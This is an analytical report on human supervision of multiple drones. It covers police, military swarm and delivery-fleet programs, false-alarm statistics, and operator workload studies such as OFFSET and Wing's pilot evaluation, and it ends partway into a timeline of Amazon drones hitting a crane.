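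A pilot can look after many more docks than there are drones in the air. Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, has permission for six in flight per pilot. Each drone can fly for up to eight hours a day, so the company calculates that one pilot position can support at least 18 installed systems, according to Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*. This works if the flights are spread evenly over 24 hours. If a storm sets off alarms at all 18 sites at once, 12 of them have to wait.

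### A police flight from call to landing

Police departments use docks for "drone as first responder" programs, which send a drone to an emergency call, often ahead of officers. In Sterling Heights, Michigan, drones leave their docks in as little as 20 seconds (FireRescue1, *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views*, 2026). Tucson, which started its program in December 2026, expects its drones to arrive in two to three minutes (FireRescue1, *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls*, 2026). The FAA's *Drone Debrief* quotes one program whose drones reach the scene three to six minutes before officers and which closes about a quarter of its calls without sending anyone.

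The pilot may sit in a drone operations center or in the room where police monitor other cameras, according to *Drone as First Responder*, CJTTEC's guide for police agencies. The table outlines a flight to a reported break-in. It combines the usual procedure with functions that DroneXL (2026) describes for the Skydio X10, a drone that many departments fly.

| Stage | What the software does | What a person decides |
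|---|---|---|
| Call | Puts the location on a map | Whether the call needs a drone |
| Launch | Opens the dock and starts the rotors | Whether the drone, the weather and the area around the dock are safe |
| Flight out | Finds a route around buildings, terrain and altitude limits | Whether to pause, descend or turn back because of another aircraft |
| Arrival | Holds position and steadies the camera | Where to look, what the picture shows and what to tell the officers |
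| Low battery | Warns the pilot | Whether to send a relief drone or stop watching |
| End of the call | Keeps the drone in place until it gets an order | When the officers no longer need the view |
| Landing | Flies home, lands and recharges | Nothing, unless an alert appears |

Avoiding other aircraft often takes the operator's attention. Most drones that fly out of the pilot's sight receive ADS-B, a radio signal in which many aircraft broadcast their positions. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) explains that the operator often has to use this information to steer clear manually, although some drones have software that does so. Gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters do not have to broadcast in the low airspace where drones fly. A drone can avoid most of them by staying below 200 feet or close to a building.

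The FAA's list of public-safety waivers had 1,600 entries at the end of November 2026, though not every department with permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight has started a first-responder program. The standard police waiver is based on one pilot per drone, and the agency considers more drones per pilot case by case, according to the FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025). Zoldi's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that FAA officials told a conference they typically limit police pilots to about four drones each. By March 2026, 14 agencies, including the New York and Las Vegas police, had permission to fly four Skydio drones per pilot, according to DroneXL, which relied on the manufacturer's announcement.

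The type of work explains the gap between 4 police drones and 30 inspection drones better than the aircraft do. The inspection drones repeat planned routes over restricted sites, while a police drone goes somewhere new each time and may have to follow someone who is trying to get away. Porat and colleagues found a similar gap between watching drones for faults and using them to follow events on the ground.

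Las Vegas police made more than 10,000 drone flights in 2025, or about 27 a day, so permission for one pilot to fly four drones matters mostly when calls overlap or a battery runs low. When a relief drone takes over, the first drone flies itself home and the pilot still has only one scene to watch. Two active calls are harder to watch because the pictures are unrelated.

If a helicopter approaches, a pilot using Skydio's software can order all four drones to pause, descend or return with a single command. This is faster than directing four separate avoidance maneuvers, but it may interrupt the view of every scene.

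Zoldi reports that applicants must show that adding aircraft does not make a collision or an injury on the ground more likely. An approval is therefore evidence of flight safety, but much weaker evidence that a pilot watching four video feeds will notice a man with a knife in one of them.

### Why most alerts can be false

A detector could help that pilot by flagging people automatically, but it can miss someone or raise a false alarm where there is nobody. Lowering its threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. When the target is rare, even a good detector will produce more false alarms than correct flags.

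Suppose a drone searches a forest for a group of 10 lost hikers and its images divide into 10,000 tiles, with one hiker in each of 10 tiles. The detector flags 90 percent of the tiles that contain a hiker and only 1 percent of the empty ones. It finds 9 hikers and misses 1. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 empty tiles. The operator gets 109 alerts, of which 9 are real:

chance that an alert is real = 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8 percent

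The detector classifies 99 percent of the tiles correctly, but 11 of every 12 alerts are false. So many tiles are empty that even a small error rate produces many false alerts.

A stricter threshold might flag 70 percent of the hikers and 0.1 percent of the empty tiles. The operator would then get 7 real alerts and about 10 false ones, which is far more pleasant to work with, but the search would miss 3 hikers instead of 1. The looser threshold is probably better for a search, while the stricter one may be better for a nightly patrol of a fence that has other alarms.

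Even the first setting saves the operator hours of work. Checking 109 alerts at 20 seconds each takes 36 minutes, while looking at all 10,000 tiles for two seconds each would take more than five and a half hours. But an operator running four such searches at once would have 436 alerts to check, which would take almost two and a half hours.

The drone could also fly back for a second picture before it alerts anyone. If errors in the two pictures were independent, alerting only when the detector triggers on both would find about 8 of the hikers and raise only 1 false alarm. In practice the errors are not independent, since a tree stump that looks like a crouching person in one picture will probably look like one in the next. A second picture from another angle should help more than one from the same angle.

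### How people respond to unreliable alerts

These calculations assume that the operator checks every alert with the same care. In 2006 the psychologists Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens published two simulator experiments that give reason to doubt this. The participants (32 in one experiment and 24 in the other, including some licensed pilots) each flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft for faults. An automatic aid alerted them to faults, but in some conditions it was often wrong.

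When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with worse performance in dealing with faults, which suggests that people had become less willing to act on alerts. Misses were associated with worse performance on the other tasks. People who could not rely on the aid to report every fault had to keep checking for faults themselves, which left less time for flying and searching.

The two effects partly overlapped. In 2007 Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley tested 32 students who had to track a moving object while monitoring a system with an automatic aid. False alarms harmed overall performance more than misses did. They made people less ready to respond to alerts and to trust the aid when it was silent, whereas misses seemed to affect only their trust in the silent aid.

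The aids in these experiments warned of system faults, not of people in a camera image, and students in a laboratory have less at stake than a search team. Still, a forest search in which 11 of every 12 alerts are false could produce the same reaction. An operator who has just dismissed 50 tree stumps may only glance at the next alert, and lowering the threshold to flag one more hiker doesn't help if the operator dismisses that hiker too. A detector that is usually right creates the opposite danger, automation bias.

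## Groups of military drones under one operator, 2015 to 2026

A police pilot with four drones has to direct each one separately, even though each flies itself. Military researchers have tried to avoid this by letting the operator give one order to a whole group, often called a swarm. The operator picks a task and an area, and software chooses the aircraft, plans their routes, prevents collisions and reassigns the work if an aircraft drops out.

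### From one order to many flight plans

Suppose a commander wants to see every side of a building. One team built software for such requests in OFFSET, a DARPA program that tested large groups of small drones and ground robots at military training sites built to resemble towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe how it works:

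1. The commander, who wears a virtual-reality headset, points at the building on a three-dimensional map and picks the command "Surveil" from a menu.
2. A program called the dispatcher chooses drones that are nearby and have suitable cameras. The walls need cameras that face forward, and the roof needs one that faces down. The commander can also choose particular drones.
3. Each drone plans its own route. It climbs above the rooftops and trees, flies to the building and descends.
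4. For some tasks, the dispatcher assigns the drones so that they stay out of one another's way. For others, the drones share their positions and keep clear of each other.
5. The drones report what they recognize, and icons appear on the map.
6. If a drone's battery runs low, another drone takes its place. Drones that have finished fly back to the launch area.

If the task fails, a synthetic voice tells the commander.

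Planning such flights by hand soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the group. Any two drones could collide, so a group of n drones has this many pairs to check:

pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2

Six drones form 15 pairs, and 80 drones form 3,160.

A good plan for the group can look like a mistake to someone watching one aircraft. Suppose drone A is 2 minutes from the east gate of a base and 3 minutes from the west gate, while drone B is 3 minutes from the east gate and 7 from the west. If A goes to the nearer gate, B needs 7 minutes to reach the other. If A goes west and B goes east, both gates are under watch within 3 minutes. An operator who sees A heading for the farther gate and doesn't know the reason may stop a drone that is working correctly. If B then fails, A can watch only one gate at a time, so someone must have set which gate takes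 priority in the software.

Fan-out is a poor measure of this kind of work because it counts vehicles, while the operator mostly deals with tasks. An operator who can follow eight tasks supervises 8 drones if each task needs one, and 80 if each needs ten. The extra drones add little work as long as none needs individual attention.

### CODE: cooperation with the link cut

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) program aimed to put several existing military drones under a single mission commander. "Denied" refers to places where an enemy jams radio links and satellite navigation. DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) describes early flights in California, for which teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon fitted small Tigershark drones with the software. The software controlled the drones' direction, height, speed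 and sensors. DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the work.

If the CODE aircraft lost their link, they were supposed to keep pursuing the commander's objectives instead of following a stored plan. They would exchange short messages and divide new work among themselves. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes a three-week test series in Arizona in which a commander gave objectives to up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. The aircraft then had to work for long periods without communications or satellite navigation. They searched for planned targets and others that appeared without warning, while simulated air defenses opposed them.

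The final demonstration, in February 2019, used six Tigersharks and up to 14 virtual aircraft in four runs. The program manager, Scott Wierzbanowski, said that procedures at the time required at least one operator per drone in the field (DARPA, 2019).

DARPA described both sets of tests as successful, but in these announcements it published no figures for missed targets, wrongly assigned tasks or the commander's workload. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for. DARPA scaled the simulated threats to match, but slower aircraft still have more time to sort out a conflict before they meet.

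Once the link is cut, the commander can no longer correct a misunderstanding, so any limits have to be in the orders before the aircraft leave. This matters most with weapons. Management by consent, in which the aircraft act only after a person approves, is impossible without a link. The commander would have to decide in advance which targets the aircraft may attack, or forbid attacks while the link is down.

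DARPA planned to hand the software to the Navy's aviation command when the program ended in 2019. The Navy had set up a laboratory to offer it to the other services, but several more steps were needed before the software could be used on routine flights.

### OFFSET: one commander and about 100 robots

The most detailed evidence on group control comes from OFFSET's last field exercise, in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Adams and colleagues measured the workload of two commanders over 12 shifts. Because of rain, four shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only virtual vehicles. In the other eight, the commander worked from a building at the training site and directed real quadcopters and wheeled robots, often with virtual ones added. The robots cost about $750 to $3,900 each.

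Their mission was to search the town for information, find an important target and secure it. Printed markers represented people, bombs and clues. Some markers had radio beacons that could "disable" a robot that came too close.

The commander wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heartbeat, breathing and posture, and a meter recorded the noise in the room. Software combined these readings into a workload score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

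| Period | Share of scores in overload | Longest unbroken overload |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 shifts | 3% | 4 min 15 s |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | 16% | 2 min 10 s |
| 16 November, rest of the shift | 5% | 3 min 35 s |
| 17 November, midday shift | 6% | 4 min 15 s |

All the other scores were in the normal range, and none indicated underload. The first 35 minutes on 16 November were a demonstration for visitors, and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. The commander had 81 drones and 10 ground robots ready and started with a plan of only eight tasks. Many robots soon got in each other's way, and the commander began giving extra orders to free them instead of waiting for the software to do it.

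The overload lasting 3 minutes 35 seconds came after the visitors had left, when the commander was trying to work out which robots were still active, which had taken simulated hits and which needed batteries. The longest overload came the next day, when the radio network kept failing. The team was restarting the system with just 30 virtual vehicles, so the size of the group can't explain the overload. The commander was manually giving orders to malfunctioning software.

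Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* presents the result as a clear yes, and Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the workload was not "undue". That fairly describes the average over the whole exercise. But a commander who is overloaded for 3 percent of a two-hour shift could spend those nearly four minutes in one spell, and a drone in trouble might get no help during that time. Adams acknowledged that the scores frequently crossed the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time, and did not call the work a final solution.

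The figure of 100 includes virtual vehicles and is a total over a period, with fewer vehicles active at any one moment. On 16 November the commander used 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes. The number of different vehicles reached 103 after the team added 30 virtual ones.

The workload scores are uncertain too. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers filled in the visual part of the score with an average from a model of one person supervising a single large drone. The noise meter did not work most of the time. Stress seems to have raised the commanders' heart rates and made their physical effort look greater than it was. The true share of overload could therefore be higher or lower than 3 percent. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so a newly trained soldier might find the work harder. The study also did not test how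 many problems the commanders failed to notice.

### What stopped the robots

A robot that stops can turn a task for the software into a task for a person.

| Cause | What happened | How the robots got going again |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | Robots leaving together blocked each other's routes | They looked for another route. If that failed, the commander could nudge them, for example by sending a drone higher |
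| Simulated hits | Drones flew back and landed. Ground robots drove to a "medic" marker if they knew where it was | A person walked through the launch area and reset the drones, once it was safe |
| Batteries | Drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes | People changed the batteries |
| Radio network | Robots needed a clear line to the base station, and outages stopped whole launches | The team restarted the network, the dispatcher and every robot |
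| Wind | In gusts of 28 miles per hour, drones of one older type began to fall out of the sky | The commander tried to recall all the drones of that type |

Group control worked worst when the commander could not leave the choice of robots to the dispatcher. During some shifts with both real and virtual drones, the dispatcher might launch a real drone when the team wanted a virtual one, which could endanger people in the launch area, so the commander had to select every drone individually. One commander felt "red lined" by this. The same commander recalled "flying blind" on another occasion, continuing to give orders while the positions on the map were at least half a minute old. A drone flying at 10 meters per second covers 300 meters in that time.

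The commanders also did not have to interpret video. In earlier exercises the team had found live pictures of little use, because their quality was poor and the network could not carry many. The drones automatically recognized printed markers, which are much easier to identify than a person with a weapon. This helps explain why one person could direct about 100 robots, far more than a police pilot's four drones. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could increase the commander's workload.

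The single commander worked with other people who watched for hazards, changed batteries, ran the dispatcher and told the commander which tasks to start. OFFSET's other team divided its work among a commander, an operator, a health engineer, a field operations officer and field support staff, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). That team's commander planned the mission but did not control the robots directly.

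On the last shift at Fort Campbell, two commanders shared control of up to 140 real robots, a form of m:N operation. One took the west side of the area and the other the east. One commander's workload scores stayed in the normal range, and that commander felt that sharing reduced the workload. The other felt that it increased the workload, because they had to talk to each other and work out whose orders had caused what. The researchers did not record this second commander's workload. This was only one shift, and the radio network failed again, so the result doesn't settle whether a second commander helps.

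Operators also have to work harder because a group rarely stays the same size. On 16 November the number of active robots fell steeply after the simulated hits and rose again when the commander relaunched them. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues tested such changes online with 34 people in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026). They showed seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants had to report its color and rate their workload.

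When the number of drones rose by two or four, participants generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number had not changed. When it fell by two or four, they tended to rate it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort remained. These differences faded with changes of eight or more, and accuracy fell after increases of that size. The results suggest adding drones a few at a time. However, the task was to spot a missing dot in short clips, which software can usually do and which leaves out the decisions a real commander has to make.

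### Cargo drones at the front in Ukraine

Ukraine's forces have used a simpler kind of group control to carry supplies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control*, published in November 2026, describes how an operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes for the whole group that avoid collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area automatically, without GPS. The operator can switch between all the drones with a click in one interface, and takes manual control only in the final minutes of the mission.

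Staggered takeoffs can also keep those manual periods apart. The ministry gives no times, but suppose each drone takes 15 minutes to reach the area and then needs 3 minutes of hand flying, and the drones leave 4 minutes apart. The first needs the operator from minute 15 to minute 18, and the second arrives at minute 19. If a headwind delays only the first drone by 3 minutes, it occupies the operator until minute 21, and the second has to wait 2 minutes. Longer gaps between takeoffs would prevent this, but the group would deliver less per hour.

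The ministry reports that the Da Vinci Wolves, a battalion among the first to use the system regularly, doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry is a party to the war and has reasons to advertise its technology. It does not give the number of deliveries, drones per operator or drones lost. More drones, more staff or better weather could also have raised the total.

The ministry also calls the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare, which is too strong a claim. A drone that does not use GPS is safe from GPS jamming, but the ministry says these drones rely on secure communications to navigate, and an enemy can try to jam those too. If the account is accurate, at least one unit routinely uses group control. The ministry was still trying to spread it more widely.

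### Spoken orders

The American military has many kinds of drones from different makers, and a commander may need different software for each. In January 2026 the Pentagon began a $100 million contest, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, for software that could direct a mixed fleet. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants the software to turn speech, text or touch into instructions for the vehicles (DIU, 2026). A commander would describe the desired result, timing and limits in plain language instead of working through menus.

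Orders in plain language are quick to give but can be vague. "Watch the bridge until dark" does not specify which side of the bridge to watch, how many drones to send or whether one may leave before its replacement arrives. The "Surveil" command in OFFSET had a fixed meaning. Software that accepts ordinary speech has to fill in such details, so the commander needs to see how it has interpreted the order before the drones move. Frank Donovan, who directed one of the groups behind the contest, said that the person in charge must always understand what the system is doing and why.

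Another safeguard is to separate translating an order from permitting it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), citing unnamed people, reports that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands for two of the competing companies and would not operate the drones or choose targets. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models help express a person's intent, while a separate set of rules can block any important action that breaks a fixed limit. The system has coordinated teams of 200 aircraft in simulation. Rules of this kind could keep a drone out of forbidden airspace, but they would not detect an error such as watching the wrong bridge.

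The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes the contest as a six-month program in five stages. Ten months after the contest began, the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the program and would publish the results when the contest ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The announcement did not include measurements of workload or of how often the software misunderstood orders.

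### Drones commanded from a fighter

The US Air Force is also moving the supervisor into the air with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones designed to fly with crewed fighters. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that in early October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 took control of one in flight for the first time. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the pilot gave the drone, a YFQ-44A, general directions and did not steer it.

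A fighter pilot has less attention to spare than an operator on the ground. At 900 kilometers per hour, the fighter travels 2.5 kilometers in the ten seconds its pilot might spend giving an order. The drone therefore has to operate by itself for long periods, and the pilot needs to be able to ignore it whenever the fighter is in danger. The October demonstration is evidence that a pilot can give such orders from the cockpit, but it involved only one drone, so it does not show how many a pilot could command in combat.

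These aircraft were still under test at the end of 2026. Another type, the FQ-42A, flew alongside crewed fighters in September, but trials of real teamwork were still to come, according to *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026). Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of the drones were in their largest evaluations so far.

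Companies elsewhere were at a similar stage. Thales had begun flight trials of a system that lets one operator control a group of drones, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports that the Israeli company Aeronautics said it had demonstrated one operator controlling several aircraft. The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, conceded in *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* that the United States had been slow to field drones and other uncrewed systems in large numbers.

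## Delivery fleets with dozens of drones per pilot, 2019 to 2026

A delivery pilot seldom gives a drone commands, unlike OFFSET's commanders, who had to choose each task for their robots. A customer's order starts the flight, software handles it from takeoff to landing, and the pilot mostly watches for a reason to stop the flight.

### A delivery pilot's shift

Wing's drones wait at launch sites called nests. When an order comes in, software assigns it to a drone, which flies to the customer, leaves the package, returns to a nest and lands. Amazon's MK30 does much the same. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* describes how the MK30 rises on six propellers, switches to flying on its wings at up to 73 miles an hour, and drops a package of up to 5 pounds from a height of about 13 feet.

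*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot's work at Wing. Julie Adams, who had also measured the workload of OFFSET's commanders, ran the study at Oregon State University with Wing. The pilot in the study had two screens. One showed a map of the drones and a weather report, and the other showed a chat window and a map of crewed aircraft that broadcast their positions. On a normal shift, pilots also talk with the staff at the nests.

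Pilots have few decisions to make. They can pause the system, which stops new departures while the drones already in the air finish their deliveries and return. Orders wait in a queue until the pilot lifts the pause. Pilots can also order an immediate landing, but they very rarely do.

Pausing takes the same effort with 90 drones in the air as with 9, which helps explain how one pilot can be responsible for so many. But pausing doesn't help a drone that already has a problem, so the drone has to respond automatically. If an MK30 meets an unexpected obstacle, or several of its systems fail, it is designed to stop flying on its wings, scan the ground for a clear spot and descend vertically.

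### Six Wing pilots and up to 96 drones

Seven Wing pilots took part in the study at one of the company's training sites. The researchers dropped one pilot's results because the simulator had the wrong settings. The other six had been in the job for one month to four and a half years. Each did two 60-minute sessions on the same day, using Wing's delivery software connected to its simulator.

In the first session, about 30 drones were in the air at a time. Three pilots had 10 nests and the other three had 24. In the second session, every pilot had 24 nests, and an average of 76 drones were in the air, with a peak of 96. The average was about 90 in the first week of testing and 62 in the second, and the researchers could not find out why.

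The researchers got these numbers by setting the maximum number of drones per pilot to 35, 45 or 200 in a simulator. The simulation covered 37 by 20 miles around Dallas–Fort Worth, a larger area than the pilots were used to, with more nests and more drones in flight. These settings are not Wing's operating limits, and they don't show how many drones one pilot currently supervises at Wing or at its competitors Zipline and Amazon.

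Every session had six ten-minute parts in the same order. Quiet periods alternated with three events: one crewed aircraft near the drones, then two, and finally bad weather. The researchers designed the aircraft encounters so that the pilot had to keep watch but did not need to pause deliveries, whereas the bad weather did require a pause.

The pilots wore a chest strap, an eye tracker, a microphone and a sensor band on each forearm. As in OFFSET, software turned the readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. This time a score below 20 counted as underload. The pilots also rated their own workload twice in each part.

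| Measure | First session, 10 nests | First session, 24 nests | Second session, 24 nests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Drones in the fleet | 120 | 446 | 446 |
| Average number in the air | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Average workload score from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Average workload rating by pilots | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers to awareness questions | 93% | 93% | 96% |

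The average sensor score was almost the same in all three conditions. The score never came close to overload and sometimes fell into underload, mostly at the start of a session while the first drones were taking off. The pilots' own ratings were lowest when they had the most drones. The questionnaire's lowest possible rating is about 14 on this scale, so an average of 18.4 means they found the work very light.

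Eye-tracking data suggest this was because pilots mainly watched crewed aircraft, and adding delivery drones doesn't increase that traffic. Pilots spent 57 percent of the recorded viewing time looking at the map of crewed aircraft, 19 percent at the map of their own drones and 4 percent at the weather report. Most of the rest was spent looking away from the displays. When the number of drones more than doubled, the share of time pilots spent looking at them fell slightly, from 21 to 18 percent.

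### A weather change that most pilots missed

The study's summary describes the pilots' situation awareness as "good to very good". The researchers tested it with three questions in each ten-minute part. Pilots had to say which aircraft in the outer ring of the traffic map was the most erratic, whether they expected to change the system's status in the next few minutes, and whether they expected its operability to change in that time.

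A pilot could have answered most of these questions correctly without noticing the encounters or the weather. In the quiet parts, any aircraft on the map counted as a correct answer to the first question. The correct answer to the other two was nearly always "no". A pilot who named an aircraft at random and answered "no" every time would have got at least 14 of the 18 questions in a session (78 percent) right.

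The weather questions were harder to answer correctly by luck, because "no" counted as correct only if the pilot had already paused deliveries. About 52 minutes into the first session, the researchers posted a report of high winds. Four of the six pilots had not acted on it when the next question came a little over two minutes later, and three still had not after more than five and a half minutes. The pilots got 7 of these 12 answers wrong, which hardly affects an average over 108 answers.

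Adams and colleagues think the pilots probably did not notice the change. The report was a line of aviation weather code on a slide, with no alarm. In their example, only the time and the wind changed, and the wind went from "16012KT" to "17022KT", meaning from 12 knots to 22. Wing's normal weather tools show live conditions, so the researchers could not use them to stage a storm. Pilots might have reacted faster with their usual tools, and an alert would probably have helped, as it did in Porat and colleagues' control room.

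The researchers also revised the briefing after the first two pilots and told the rest roughly when the weather report would change. This makes the results harder to compare, but a lack of warning cannot explain all the delays, since at least two of the four late pilots must have been warned. Pilots performed better in the second session, where the problem was low cloud, although one who had been late in the first session still answered a weather question wrongly.

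A late pause matters more in a larger fleet, even if the pilot's workload stays the same. If departures are steady, the number of drones that leave during a delay is:

extra departures = (drones in the air / minutes per flight) × minutes of delay

If each flight takes 10 minutes and 30 drones are in the air, three leave every minute, so 15 more go out into the wind during a five-minute delay. With 90 in the air, 45 more do. The workload and awareness scores do not measure this effect.

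### The workload model

Before looking at the pilots' results, it helps to know what the researchers' model predicted. They used IMPRINT Pro, a program that estimates the workload of a job from its separate tasks. Left to itself, the program adds the same amount of work for every drone. Adams and colleagues replaced that rule with one in which each extra drone adds less than the one before:

w = a(1 + r ln n)

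Here w is the workload, a is the workload of watching a single drone, n is the number of drones, ln is the natural logarithm and r is the rate that sets how quickly the workload grows. The researchers reasoned that a person searching a screen takes in a group of objects more efficiently than the same objects one at a time. They set r at 0.5, based on OFFSET and an earlier project for the FAA, not on measurements of delivery pilots.

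With one drone, ln n is zero and the workload is a. With 30 drones it is 2.70a, and with 90 it is 3.25a. Going from 30 to 90 drones adds about 20 percent to the workload, whereas under the program's original rule the workload would triple. In the new model, every doubling of the fleet adds about 0.35a, whether from 2 to 4 drones or from 50 to 100.

Even this gentle curve greatly overestimated the pilots' workload. The model predicted average scores of 78 for the first session and 92 for the second, both well into overload, while the sensors measured about 29 in each. For the part with two crewed aircraft, the model predicted 102 and 119, above the top of the sensors' 100-point scale, but measured workload averaged between 26 and 28. The model treated the two encounters as separate tasks, although the pilots could often watch both aircraft at once.

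Adams and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of the program and the lack of good models for this kind of work. The eye-tracking results suggest that if pilots spend most of their time on other air traffic, the amount of that traffic and the size of the area could matter more than the number of delivery drones. The researchers planned to vary the size and geography of the area in a second phase.

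The study doesn't confirm the logarithmic rule. The model predicted that workload would be 18 percent higher in the second session, but the sensors detected no increase. The results fit a flat line better than either the logarithmic curve or the original straight line, at least between 30 and 90 drones on an uneventful day.

### Did the study debunk the older theory?

Adams and colleagues go too far in writing that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot perform worse. But the study does give good reason to doubt that workload must rise with every added drone. It used working pilots and their real software, and it measured more than their opinions. It is probably the closest public test of a delivery pilot's job with this many aircraft.

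All six pilots handled the larger fleet in their second session, after an hour of practice with the same order of events. Practice tends to make work easier, so it could have hidden an increase in workload caused by the extra drones. Several pilots said during the first session that they did not know what to expect, and pilots checked the written instructions and asked questions much less often in the second, which suggests that practice had an effect. Before the study, the researchers calculated that six people gave them an 89 percent chance of detecting certain medium-sized effects. Giving half the pilots the larger fleet first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the fleet, which more statistical power would not do.

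The pilots also had few tasks involving individual drones. No drone lost its link, drifted off course or reported a false altitude. The researchers left out the landing command to make the results less variable, and the pilots did not have to communicate with the nests. The results therefore show how hard it is to monitor a fleet that is working normally. Only the weather required the pilots to intervene, and most of them responded late the first time.

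The participants were employees testing their employer's system, and the employer helped design the project. They knew the software better than outsiders would, which makes the simulation more realistic, but the results might not hold for a new pilot or another company's drones.

Wing's results also fit the older theory better than the claim implies. The fan-out equation already allows a very large fleet when the drones hardly ever need help, and Wing's simulated drones were close to that case. The results would have been evidence against the equation if the drones had often needed individual help and the pilots had still coped with 90 of them.

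The low workload is relevant to Bainbridge's concern about supervisors with too little to do. The pilots rated even the busiest condition close to the bottom of the workload scale, although a 60-minute session with a question every few minutes and an event in every other part is far more stimulating than a quiet afternoon shift.

### Rerouting drones in NASA's delivery simulations

In 2022 NASA's Ames Research Center, working with the aircraft company Joby Aviation, published a simulation of food deliveries around San Diego that studied pilots who must deal with individual drones. *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, by Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, describes the setup. Twelve pilots took part, but the researchers used only the last ten pilots' results because the scenarios had to be corrected after the first two.

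Each pilot supervised 12 drones in four trials of about 15 minutes. Twice in each trial, part of a flight corridor closed, as it might when a fire department needs the airspace. Each closure blocked the routes of two or four drones, and the pilot had to reroute them all. In half the trials, the software suggested new routes, but these didn't account for the height of the ground, so the pilot sometimes had to correct them.

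Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the pilots worked from home. They watched the screen over a video call and spoke their commands to a researcher, who entered them. This divided the work between two people and probably slowed it down, so the pilots' ratings can't be compared directly with those of someone working alone.

Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues (2022) report in *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* that the pilots nearly always kept the drones out of the closed airspace, with or without suggestions. With suggestions, they responded faster, chose more efficient routes and rated their workload significantly lower. High ground mostly added steps, since the pilots often had to send a drone more than one correction.

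Chandarana and colleagues then tried to predict from the pilots' actions whether they would rate a trial as harder or easier than the median. Guessing would be right about half the time. Their models were right 76 percent of the time for effort, 75 percent for mental demand, 66 percent for time pressure and 64 percent for frustration, though with only ten pilots the exact percentages mean little. The time a pilot took to send a drone its first new route was useful in all four models, while the number of drones affected was useful only in the model for effort. Since the time to the first new route includes the time a pilot needs to turn their attention to the drone, the researchers see this as support for Cummings and Mitchell's point about the time lost to reorienting.

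A later study from Rice University, with co-authors at NASA's Langley Research Center, compared operator workload with 6 and 12 drones. In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed ten experienced drone users videos of simulated deliveries, from planning to return. The average workload rating was 8.81 with 6 drones and 10.26 with 12, an increase of 16 percent. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061), but ten people are too few to rule out a real difference.

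The Rice participants only watched, so they had to imagine how hard the work would be. One said that six drones was "already a lot" and that four was the cutoff, while Wing's pilots rated 76 drones as very light work. The two groups may have been picturing different jobs. The Rice participants saw a screen with a camera view from each drone and were asked about checking batteries and landing areas, whereas Wing's pilots had software that did such checks. The Rice participants also generally wanted automation to do most of the work. On a scale from 0 (fully manual) to 100 (fully automatic), their average rating was 84 for the return flight and 66 for delivery itself. The delivery rating was not significantly different from no preference.

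NASA's simulation and Wing's results together suggest that the number of drones matters most when each one needs a separate decision. A pilot can pause a fleet of 90 with one command. But if a closure blocked the routes of a third of that fleet and the pilot had to reroute each drone, the pilot would have to make 30 decisions at once, as with the requests in the earlier storm example.

### Two drones and one crane

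On 1 October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the safety board's files, has the investigators' account of the first collision and a separate file on the second drone (NTSB Reports, 2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | The mobile crane arrives at the building site |
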